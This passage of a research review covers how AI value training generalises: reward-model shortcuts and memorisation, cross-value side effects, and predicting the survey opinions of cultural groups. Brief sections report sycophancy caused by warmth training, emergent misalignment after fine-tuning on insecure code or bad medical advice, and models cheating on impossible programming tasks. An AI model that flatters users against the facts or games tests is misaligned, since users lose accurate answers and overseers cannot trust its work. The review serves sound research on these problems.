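3. The researchers swap the surface features and ask which option the same user would choose: *v*₁ with *s*₂, or *v*₂ with *s*₁.

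In one set of examples, a user choosing AI tools for legal work always prefers a tool that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. In the test question, the tool that avoids harm gives few updates, and the one that corrects past errors gives many.

The score, called the deep value generalization rate, is the share of the *K* test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's preferred value:

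rate = (1/*K*) Σᵢ 𝟙[the model's answer to question *i* is (*v*₁, *s*₂)].

A model that always follows the value scores 100%, one that always follows the surface preference scores 0%, and guessing gets 50%. The researchers asked each of nine models about 12,000 questions. They also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample, one telling the model to go by the user's underlying values and one asking it to reason before answering. These are the results for five of the models and the overall averages:

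| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow underlying values | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| All nine models | 30% | 33% | 25% |

Every model scored below 50%. A model that ignored the examples would have scored about 50%, because each value was sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected. The models therefore did learn from the examples, but mostly learned the surface preference. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five pairs compared. Reasoning before answering lowered the score, perhaps because the models' written reasons often mentioned the surface features.

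The models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, and they did worst on honesty and self-improvement. They tended to do better on values they rated as uncommon and easy to distinguish from others. This is only a correlation across 11 familiar values, but it gives some hope that a model would notice an unusual one.

### Is following the value the right answer?

The examples support both explanations equally, so they can't show that the value is the right one. Suppose an observer thinks that a user follows either the value or the surface preference, and that either kind of user would certainly make the choices in the examples. By Bayes' rule,

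P(value | choices) / P(surface | choices) = P(value) / P(surface).

The examples cancel out, leaving the observer with their prior beliefs about how people choose AI tools, so 40 examples are no more informative than five. The models' scores fit this pattern, at 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40.

If values are harder to recognise than surface features, the examples may even favour the surface preference. Suppose a user who follows the value picks the expected option 90% of the time, because it is sometimes unclear which option serves the value, and a user who follows the surface preference picks it 99% of the time. Twenty expected choices in a row are then almost seven times as likely from the second user (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 against 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This effect probably doesn't explain the models' answers, because it would have made their scores fall sharply as the number of examples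 rose.

Calling the value the correct answer is therefore a normative choice. Ashkinaze and colleagues defend it with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want, but they accept that following the value is not always reasonable. Some surface preferences are also sensible reasons for choosing a tool. A lawyer might well care more about regular updates than about whether the tool prioritises avoiding harm over correcting errors.

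The prompt about underlying values largely answers this objection, because it tells the model what to do when the two conflict. It still raised the average by only three points. The researchers conclude that models have difficulty inferring which value lies behind a set of choices. In a separate check, when they told language models which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time. However, the wording of the options may have made the inference harder. One example says that regular updates provide transparency, which "may help anticipate and prevent any potential issues". A reader could easily take frequent updates as part of avoiding harm.

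Human scores would show how hard the inference is, but the researchers did not give people the main test. In the check where the researchers named the preferred value, crowdworkers picked the matching option 91% of the time, slightly less often than the models. If people also scored 30% on the main test, the models' result would look much less like a failure.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test also concerns learning from a prompt, and training a reward model on thousands of varied choices might work better. A system can often remove the ambiguity by asking the user. If the user's choices are consistent, the system can learn more from one choice between a careful, casual assistant and a reckless, formal one than from another forty examples in which care and formality occur together.

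### What reward models memorise

In large preference datasets, values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly, so a reward model could in principle learn to separate them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what a model with one billion parameters learned from two such datasets. One was PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs of responses, and the other was Community, with 137,000. For each dataset, they trained the model on 25 overlapping samples. Every pair was in 20 of the samples and missing from five. They then measured memorisation as

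average P(correct | pair in training) − average P(correct | pair held out).

If the model gives the user's choice a probability of 90% after training on it and 60% without training on it, the memorisation score is 0.3. The researchers divided the data by user, so each held-out pair came from someone whose data was not used in that round of training. To find out what the model relied on, they used 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and refusal, and information about the users and conversations.

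The model memorised many pairs that should have been easy. When a user rated one response far above the other, the model did very well if the pair was in its training data, but on held-out pairs the size of the gap made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would learn general rules for such obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. The Bradley-Terry loss partly explains why this doesn't happen, because it keeps falling as the margin grows, even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Raising the margin from one point to three cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05. The training objective for PRISM also used the users' ratings directly, which may have strengthened the effect, but the researchers also found the effect in Community, where the objective did not use ratings directly.

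The model also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were put together. Twenty-one language models wrote the responses in PRISM, and the reward model learned to favour the style of the models that people usually preferred. It did much worse on held-out pairs in which the user had chosen a response from a less popular model. In Community, it did poorly on held-out users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

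On unseen pairs, the model relied too heavily on simple rules, such as preferring longer responses and those that comply with the request. It learned exceptions mainly by memorising them. This is a problem for values that sometimes require a refusal. For example, a reward model may learn that a polite refusal to reveal a colleague's salary was the better response in one user's conversation, but give a low score to an equally good refusal in a new user's conversation.

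These findings are associations and do not prove what the model computes internally. Each pair was held out only five times, so the individual estimates are noisy. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The study did not cover implicit reward models, which depend even more on particular words.

People's ratings can also depend on wording. When they do, a reward model that learns surface features is reproducing its training data accurately. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes two responses that meant the same thing but were rated 100 points apart, one saying "boron control systems" and the other "boron levels".

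### Correcting several shortcuts at once

Researchers call a surface feature a shortcut if a model uses it in place of the reason people preferred a response. Many remedies deal with one shortcut at a time, usually length. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct several together. They measure the length and variety of vocabulary of each response, and have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Training then minimises

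−log σ(Δ*r* − λ₁*K*) + λ₂*R*,

where Δ*r* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the corrections. *K* is close to one when the two responses have similar surface features and close to zero when they differ a lot. The model therefore needs a larger margin on pairs where surface features can't explain the choice. *R* adds up the squared correlations between the model's scores and each surface feature, so the model pays a penalty if, for example, its scores rise with length.

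The corrected model scored 87.8% on the general benchmark RewardBench, against 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size from the project that assembled the training data. On RM-Bench, which was designed to expose shortcuts, it had the highest average of 13 models, 71.0%, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But on the benchmark's hard items, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, it scored only 46.9%, worse than guessing and lower than five of the other models. Removing the average correlation with a shortcut is evidently not enough to make a model rank responses correctly when the shortcut is misleading.

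Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for the training pairs that encourage shortcuts. They use simple rules to change the formatting, tone or wordiness of the chosen response while keeping its content, then check how far the reward model's margin moves. The more it moves, the less the pair counts in that training step:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity).

Sensitivity is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the model now prefers the rejected response. A pair whose margin moves by 0.4 without reversing the preference therefore gets a weight of 0.6.

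This method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard items from 41.3% to 50.0%, the level expected from guessing, for a model with four billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with eight billion. Accuracy on easy items hardly changed. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard items fell to 38.5%, below that of the uncorrected version. They suggest that the model had not yet formed the shortcuts the method was supposed to detect.

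Neither method was tested on an unseen value, and both require someone to decide what counts as a shortcut. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate qualities that included creativity and helpfulness, which many users want for their own sake. Formality could be a shortcut in one community but a sign of respect in another, and a reward model trained to ignore it would then serve the second community less well.

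### The same aim in a different dataset

We can also check whether a reward model has learned more than the quirks of one dataset by testing it on another dataset with the same stated aim. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness, with three datasets for each. The paper studies weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

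A small reward model learned from the original preference labels on half of a dataset. It then labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. The table shows how often Llama models trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 ranked pairs correctly on that dataset and on two other helpfulness datasets. The small model has one billion parameters and the large one eight billion. For comparison, the last row gives the large model's score when its training data came from the same dataset as the test.

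| Model and labels | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original labels | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model, small model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Large model, original labels from the test dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

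The large model trained on the small model's labels looked successful on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels were only part of the cause, because the same model trained on the original labels reached just 61.0% there. Across all datasets and two model families, models trained on weak labels scored 6.4 points lower than models trained on the test dataset itself. Le and colleagues attribute 5.2 of those points to the change of dataset and only 1.2 to the weak labels.

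Anchoring, the proposed remedy, adds a penalty to the loss when the student's internal representations of responses move away from those of the pretrained model. It cut the part of the gap due to weak labels to 0.2 points but could not remove the 5.2 points that remain even with the original labels. It also failed in some cases. For example, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its small teacher. Where anchoring helps, some of what transfers probably comes from pretraining rather than the preference data.

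Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap between datasets, because the datasets also differ in response length and in how they were labelled. The average preferred response is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people grade each pair in HelpSteer3, Anthropic's labels are simple choices between two responses, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. These raters may mean different things by "helpful", so a reward model could learn HelpSteer3's standard perfectly and still get many of Anthropic's pairs wrong. Researchers could test this by having the people who labelled one dataset label a sample from the other. If a reward model trained on their original labels agreed with them on the new responses, it would have learned their standard, and the rest of the gap would come from a difference in what the two groups of raters value.

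## How does training on one value change behaviour on others?

A model trained on one value can pick up surface features along with it, and can also change how it treats other values. This cross-value transfer can be large and follow similar patterns in different models. But it concerns the model's own conduct, so it provides little evidence about whether the model can serve a person whose values were missing from its training.

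### Training on 49 values, one at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* reports the most extensive measurements. Liu and colleagues started with 211 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They removed duplicates, rules that a single reply couldn't show, and rules whose opposite a model would refuse to demonstrate, which left 66 values. Most are more specific than honesty or fairness. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work when the author hopes for praise, and helping with a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns.

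The study used four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen. It trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of 49 values and two methods, DPO and SFT, which makes 392 trained models. Public preference data contained too few examples of the other 17 values, so the study used those only for testing.

Each test scenario sets two values against each other. For example, an anxious novelist might ask whether a weak chapter is ready to publish, and an honest reply would not be reassuring. Another language model rates how far the reply supports each value. There are 11,188 scenarios, or about 340 for each value. The model's adherence to a value is its average rating for that value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

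If adherence is *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, the cross-value score is

(*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if adherence rises, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's adherence to fairness from 0.60 to 0.70. This closes a quarter of the 0.40 gap to perfect adherence, so the score is 0.25. If adherence fell to 0.45 instead, the model would lose a quarter of its original 0.60, and the score would be −0.25. Scores of equal size can therefore represent different changes in adherence, here a rise of 0.10 and a fall of 0.15.

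Training had an average effect of 0.26 to 0.42 on the value it targeted, depending on the model and method. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the targeted value and 0.18 on the other values, counting rises and falls alike. The average side effect was therefore more than half the size of the intended effect, and the largest fall in another value was −0.79. Liu and colleagues still call the training targeted because it affected other values less than the intended one.

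Some of the falls in score may result from the test's design, because every scenario forces a choice between two values. A model that moves towards one usually moves away from the other, so it can't improve on all 66 at once. A negative score means that the model gave a value less priority in conflicts after training, but it may still act on that value when nothing competes with it.

The DPO data also included some training signal for the untrained values, because one pair of responses can bear on several values and the researchers assigned each pair to only one. If the more honest response in a pair was also less padded, a model trained on honesty would get some direct training in brevity too.

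### Predicting the side effects

Developers would like to know about side effects before they train a model. As noted earlier, similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicts them, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Comparing what happens inside the model worked much better. The most successful approach uses what researchers call persona vectors:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions in ways that support a value, and then in ways that oppose it.
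2. Record the average activations (the numbers that a layer of the network computes) for each set of answers.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result is the value's persona vector.
4. Measure how closely two values' vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).

The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45. This makes sense if transfer depends on behaviour that two values share. For example, resisting a crowd's opinion and giving honest feedback on a poem have little vocabulary in common, but both require the model to tell people things they may not want to hear.

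A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding which side effects to test for, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues calculate that no symmetric measure could have achieved a correlation above about 0.89. Computing the persona vectors from the DPO training pairs instead of generic examples did not significantly improve the correlation.

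The vectors are similarly arranged in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues used the vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups: care for the user's relationships and emotional growth, rigour, the long-term welfare of society, and integrity. These groups matched the measured transfer 2.6 standard deviations better than random groupings did, compared with 1.6 for a grouping that drew on theories of human values, including Schwartz's, and 0.95 for one based on written descriptions. Theories of how values are related in people therefore seem to be some guide to how they are related in language models, but the vectors seem to be a better one.

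*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tests whether such directions can be combined. It fits directions for conflicts between pairs of values, using ten values and five models, and then combines them to construct the direction for a held-out pair. In the simplest case, subtracting "privacy over helpfulness" from "honesty over helpfulness" leaves "honesty over privacy". This worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, and less well for conflicts between protective values that had few links to the pairs in the data. Each value in a held-out pair had already appeared in other pairs, so the test covered only new combinations of familiar values. The method cannot construct a direction for a value that appears in none of the fitted pairs.

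### Coherent values and robustness

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model retains its values better when they fit together. They defined the coherence of a set of values as the average similarity between the persona vectors of each pair of values in the set. They drew 64 sets of six values, ranging from low to high coherence, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set with DPO.

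Researchers tested a model's robustness by inserting a reply that went against its trained values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and then having the user say "Tell me more". In one scenario, a user wanted a definite answer about pruning roses before a frost. The inserted reply confidently recommended light pruning and said there was no need to consult a local expert. A robust model would return to its trained values in the next reply.

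Models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43 across the 64 models. Two other measures of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62. When coherence was calculated from written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

The explanation may simply be the amount of training data. Each value had 2,000 training examples, but if six values call for much the same behaviour, that behaviour effectively gets up to 12,000. The experiment used only one model and one training method. A robust model, one that returns to its trained values, will also be harder to adapt when a new user has good reasons for wanting different priorities. The test used only inserted replies that opposed the training, so it can't show whether coherent models also resist reasonable requests.

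### Do DPO and SFT transfer in the same way?

The study's appendices compare the full pattern of cross-value scores between training runs, leaving out each run's effect on its own target:

| Runs compared | Correlation between patterns |
|---|---|
| DPO on two different models | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| SFT on two different models | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| DPO and SFT, on the same or different models | 0.58 to 0.69 |

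Switching between DPO and SFT changed the side effects more than switching to another model family or to a model four times as large. But the two methods also had different training data and starting models, as described earlier, while all the runs within each method used the same data. The data could explain the whole pattern in the table, so these results don't establish that estimating values and imitating behaviour generalise differently.

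Another Qwen model wrote the SFT examples under an instruction to put the chosen value above everything else, including the user's requests. A model that imitates these examples may learn single-mindedness or the other model's habits along with the value. For this reason, and because it includes no explicit reward model, the comparison is not a clean test of estimation against imitation.

Some transfer may have little to do with the value in the training data. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which studies steering a model by adjusting its activations, points out that some values are easy to strengthen whichever value the researchers steer towards, and that steering towards certain values strongly affects all the others. It corrects for both tendencies before looking for links between particular values. Liu and colleagues correlate runs using unadjusted scores, so values that shift easily under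 any training would make all the runs look more alike.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured this general drift in one model by training it without targeting any particular trait. Drift alone predicted the side effects of SFT with a correlation of 0.58. The paper also checked whether the effect of trait A on trait B matches the effect of B on A. The correlation was 0.56 for a reinforcement learning method but only 0.18 for SFT. With SFT, training a model on a harmful trait would therefore be an unreliable way to find out which harmless traits might encourage it. The best predictor of one model's side effects was the side effects in other models trained with the same method and data, which fits the table above.

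### When a good value brings a bad one

Warmth is a well-documented example of a welcome trait with unwelcome side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real chatbot responses and rewrote them to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the new versions, including GPT-4o. The warm models made more mistakes on every kind of question tested:

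| Questions about | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Fine-tuning models to be warmer raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after controlling for differences between tasks and models. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 when they said they were sad. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the increase. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that the models had learned this association from human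 text.

The side effects would have been easy to miss because, with one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight models on each of 15 values and looked for side effects. The values included honesty, privacy and humour, as well as deception and violence for comparison. Training on one value often strengthened related ones. For example, training on justice also increased fairness, and training on creativity also increased innovation. Models trained on empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests. Models trained on creativity refused fewer, and complied even more often than those trained on violence or deception. Training on any of the 15 values made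 the models more empathetic and validating towards users, which the researchers interpret as a move towards sycophancy.

However, the training may not have caused most of this. The tests of validation and refusal used trained models that were also instructed to express the value. In one Mistral model, the target value appeared in 2.8% of responses with neither training nor the instruction, 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. The instruction may also account for much of the change in tone.

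An increase in validating language is also not always a fault, since users are sometimes right and sometimes need comfort. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or challenged the user. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge reward sycophancy, and used such judges to train a small Llama model by reinforcement learning. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised the value than when they suppressed it. With randomly chosen values, it rose in some cases and fell in others, which casts doubt on the idea that training on any value at all makes a model sycophantic.

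### When harm or good conduct spreads

Harmful training can have much broader effects. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became severely misaligned in unrelated settings, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a similar effect after fine-tuning a model to give bad medical advice. The first column of figures below shows how far that model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1. The second shows the results of the same fine-tuning on a model that had first learned beneficial traits through reinforcement learning.

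| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The ordinary model got worse on general alignment by about as much as on medicine, although its training concerned only medicine. The model trained with reinforcement learning on beneficial traits got worse mainly on medicine. But the ordinary model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

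Training on good conduct can also improve behaviour that the training did not cover. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote scenarios that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in settings such as medicine, law and education. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these scenarios. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and scored an average of 9.1 points higher across all 53. In a stricter version, they added only health scenarios and tested the model only on other subjects. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

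The gain depended on which behaviour was rewarded. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. On the questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

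These experiments mostly tested trained values in new settings. Impressively, a model rewarded for honesty about medicine became less deceptive elsewhere. Some of the tests may cover values the models were not rewarded for, but they overlap heavily with the 15 traits.

Training on one value may strengthen a general tendency to be good, which the model already associates with many kinds of conduct, or it may teach the model a particular ethical outlook. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tries to distinguish these explanations by training models on constitutions that are, for example, consequentialist or based on virtue. Training on virtue moved the model as expected, but the original model already favoured virtue ethics, so this result can't separate the two explanations. A general tendency to be good would help with values that nearly everyone shares,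 but a model couldn't use it to work out which pan a kosher household uses for milk, or whose side to take when decent people disagree.

### Why better conduct does not mean serving a newcomer

When training on one value changes a model's behaviour on another, it does so for every user. If training on honesty makes a model choose blunt criticism over gentle criticism 70% of the time instead of 60%, a user who always wants bluntness gets it 10 percentage points more often, and a user who always wants gentleness gets it 10 points less often. Averaged across the two users, the model still gives the preferred kind of criticism 50% of the time.

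A higher score is also not always better for a single person. Someone might want blunt criticism of serious faults and gentle treatment of small ones, and so want bluntness half of the time. A rise in bluntness from 60% to 70% would be worse for them, but its cross-value score would be 0.25. The score rewards any increase, even though serving this person requires giving bluntness the right weight in the right cases.

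A few of the 66 values come closer to what a newcomer needs because they concern how a model responds to other people's values, such as respecting a user's chosen approach, adapting to stated preferences about language, and answering knowledgeably within religious and cultural frameworks. If training on some other value strengthened these, a kosher household might well benefit. But the model would still need information about the household's rules, from its pretraining, a description or the household's own choices.

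Giving a model that information also has risks. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so information about the user does not fully explain the increase. Agreeing with people sometimes conflicts with acting on their values, though the two are easily confused. If a kosher household wrongly believes that a sauce contains no milk, an assistant that agrees with them helps them break their own rules.

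## Do the methods carry over to groups and cultures missing from training?

Alignment researchers test generalisation using existing surveys that asked large samples of people in many countries what they value. They train a model on some groups' answers, or on the answers to some questions, and check how well it predicts the rest. Fine-tuning improves predictions for countries and groups that were missing from training. However, most of the improvement seems to come from learning how people in general answer, and the predictions can badly misrepresent some populations.

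Researchers usually take their data on values in different countries from the World Values Survey (WVS). Between 2017 and 2022, its interviewers asked more than 80,000 people in 66 countries the same questions about family, religion, trust and politics. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that other evidence of values, such as everyday speech, does not yet cover as many countries in a comparable form. For the United States, researchers often use polls by the Pew Research Center.

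A typical test item asks how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. In the survey, 15% of Andorrans were very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. The model gives each option a probability, and the error is the distance between its probabilities and these percentages.

Training usually minimises the KL divergence between the two distributions. Apart from a constant, this divergence equals the imitation loss averaged over the respondents, so most of these studies test imitation learning rather than value estimation.

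### New questions for a familiar population

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 questions from Pew's American panel. The mean distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen.

Language models often put too much probability on one option when people are divided, so some of this gain may come from correcting overconfidence rather than from learning people's opinions. Jo also rescaled the original model's confidence by the same amount for every question, and this alone reduced the distance to 0.17. That is more than half of the improvement, and it required teaching the model nothing about particular questions.

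In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination brought the model closer to public opinion, but the gain depended on how closely related the topics were. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies and AI helped most with questions about technology's place in everyday life. Better-adjusted confidence could explain a general improvement, but it doesn't explain why related topics gained more.

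Training also changed other abilities in unexpected ways. Training on opinions lowered the model's scores in almost all of the 15 subjects sampled from a general-knowledge test. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised the scores, but the model cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without the punchline. Jo held out questions and topics but used only one population, the American public, so these results don't show whether a model can predict the answers of people it never trained on.

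### Leaving out whole countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) held some populations out of training. They trained models on answers to 150 World Values Survey questions from people in 46 countries. They tested the models on eight African countries, on 11 countries with medium GDP, and on questions about other topics. As a check, they repeated the test with the correct country's name replaced by a randomly chosen one. The table shows the error of a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

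| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.145 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

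Fine-tuning more than halved the model's error for unseen countries when it had trained on 46 other countries' answers to the same questions. But nearly four-fifths of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country instead, as did about 95% of the gain on new questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people anywhere tend to answer a survey.

Even that small part may be an overestimate, because a wrong country name can make the model's predictions worse. A prediction for the world as a whole would probably have been more accurate than one for a random country. Cao and colleagues also found that the predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did.

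Suh and colleagues tested this within the United States. They fine-tuned models on 22 groups, none defined by age, then asked the models to predict the opinions of people of different ages on new questions. For these age groups, fine-tuning closed 45% of the gap between the model's original error and the lowest error that sampling allows, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. Among the age groups, the largest remaining error was for people over 65.

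The model's predictions also depended on the group's name. Although it was trained on only two levels of education, its predictions for four other levels differed from one another in much the same pattern as the real answers did. The untrained model's predictions showed no such pattern.

These "unseen" groups were not entirely new to the model, though. The training data included averages for college graduates and for Southerners, and a 25-year-old graduate from the South counts towards both, so young people had already contributed to training. Three of the four new education levels also lie between the two used in training.

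In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) described each respondent by 11 characteristics, including country, religion, income and occupation, and used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing the respondent's actual answer. Training on ten countries raised accuracy on eight others, including Nigeria, Iran and Australia, by 16.2 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but by only 5.3 points for one with eight billion. Accuracy also rose on questions from seven new categories of value, but the two larger models' predicted distributions of answers to those questions became slightly less accurate.

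Zhu and colleagues conclude that values depend largely on personal characteristics that matter across borders. But the prompts still named the country, so the models could also have used information about it from pretraining. The researchers also made the data easier to predict by removing answers on which people with identical descriptions disagreed. Accuracy was much lower on the values that people within a country disagreed about most.

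### When the model already knows the group

Pretraining data may cover a country that the fine-tuning data leaves out, as with the kosher household. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how three models represent countries internally with how people in 43 of those countries answered the WVS. Countries that a model represented as similar tended to have similar values, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.52. Geographical distance alone gave a correlation of 0.25.

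Examples may sometimes help by showing the model how to do the task, whatever culture they come from. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested a model on everyday customs in the Arab world. Twelve examples from Indonesia or the United States raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 52% to about 69%, as much as Arab examples did. These questions tested knowledge of customs, not values, but the result suggests that better performance on an unfamiliar culture doesn't always mean the model understands that culture.

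Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, deliberately make use of what a model already knows. Their method builds a list of a group's likely opinions without asking anyone:

1. Take a set of survey questions and guess the group's answers at random.
2. Change one answer, and usually keep the change if the answers become easier for the language model to predict from one another.
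3. Repeat this many times, from several random starting points, and keep the most consistent set of answers.
4. Put these answers in a prompt as examples, and have a chat version of the model answer new questions as the group would.

The researchers compared these inferred answers with human ones on four benchmarks, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Inferred answers as examples | Human answers as examples |
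|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA: opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA: opinions of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring: preferred styles of reply | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench: written answers on US politics, scored out of 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Without examples, the model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. The inferred answers contained more mistakes than the human ones, so Mahbub and colleagues tested whether they were useful because they were consistent with each other. They made the answers inconsistent while keeping the same number correct. They report that accuracy was roughly eight points lower on the two opinion surveys with these altered answers, although their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show a difference of about five.

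The study held out questions, not groups. No human supplied the inferred answers, so the information about each group must have come from pretraining. The results are good evidence that a large model has learned a lot about many groups' values, but they don't show that it could infer the values of a group it knew nothing about. Smaller models recovered less of the benefit of human examples on GlobalOpinionQA, and the inferred answers made the weakest model worse on three of the four benchmarks.

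Human answers helped most where the model's picture of a group was poor. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, the researchers added four human answers each, one for each of four rounds of testing. They compared three ways of choosing the questions:

| Country | Answers that fitted worst with the rest | Predictions the chat model was least sure of | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
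| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |

The most useful human labels were therefore on questions where the inferred answer was hardest to predict from the group's other answers. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points. Since a single label per round had such a large effect, the method must have settled on a consistent but largely wrong account of Nigerian opinion. The researchers attribute the weak results for these countries to sparse pretraining data, but data on Britain is unlikely to be sparse. They also used a single random seed, so the size of the gain may not be reliable.

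### Accurate averages and missing disagreement

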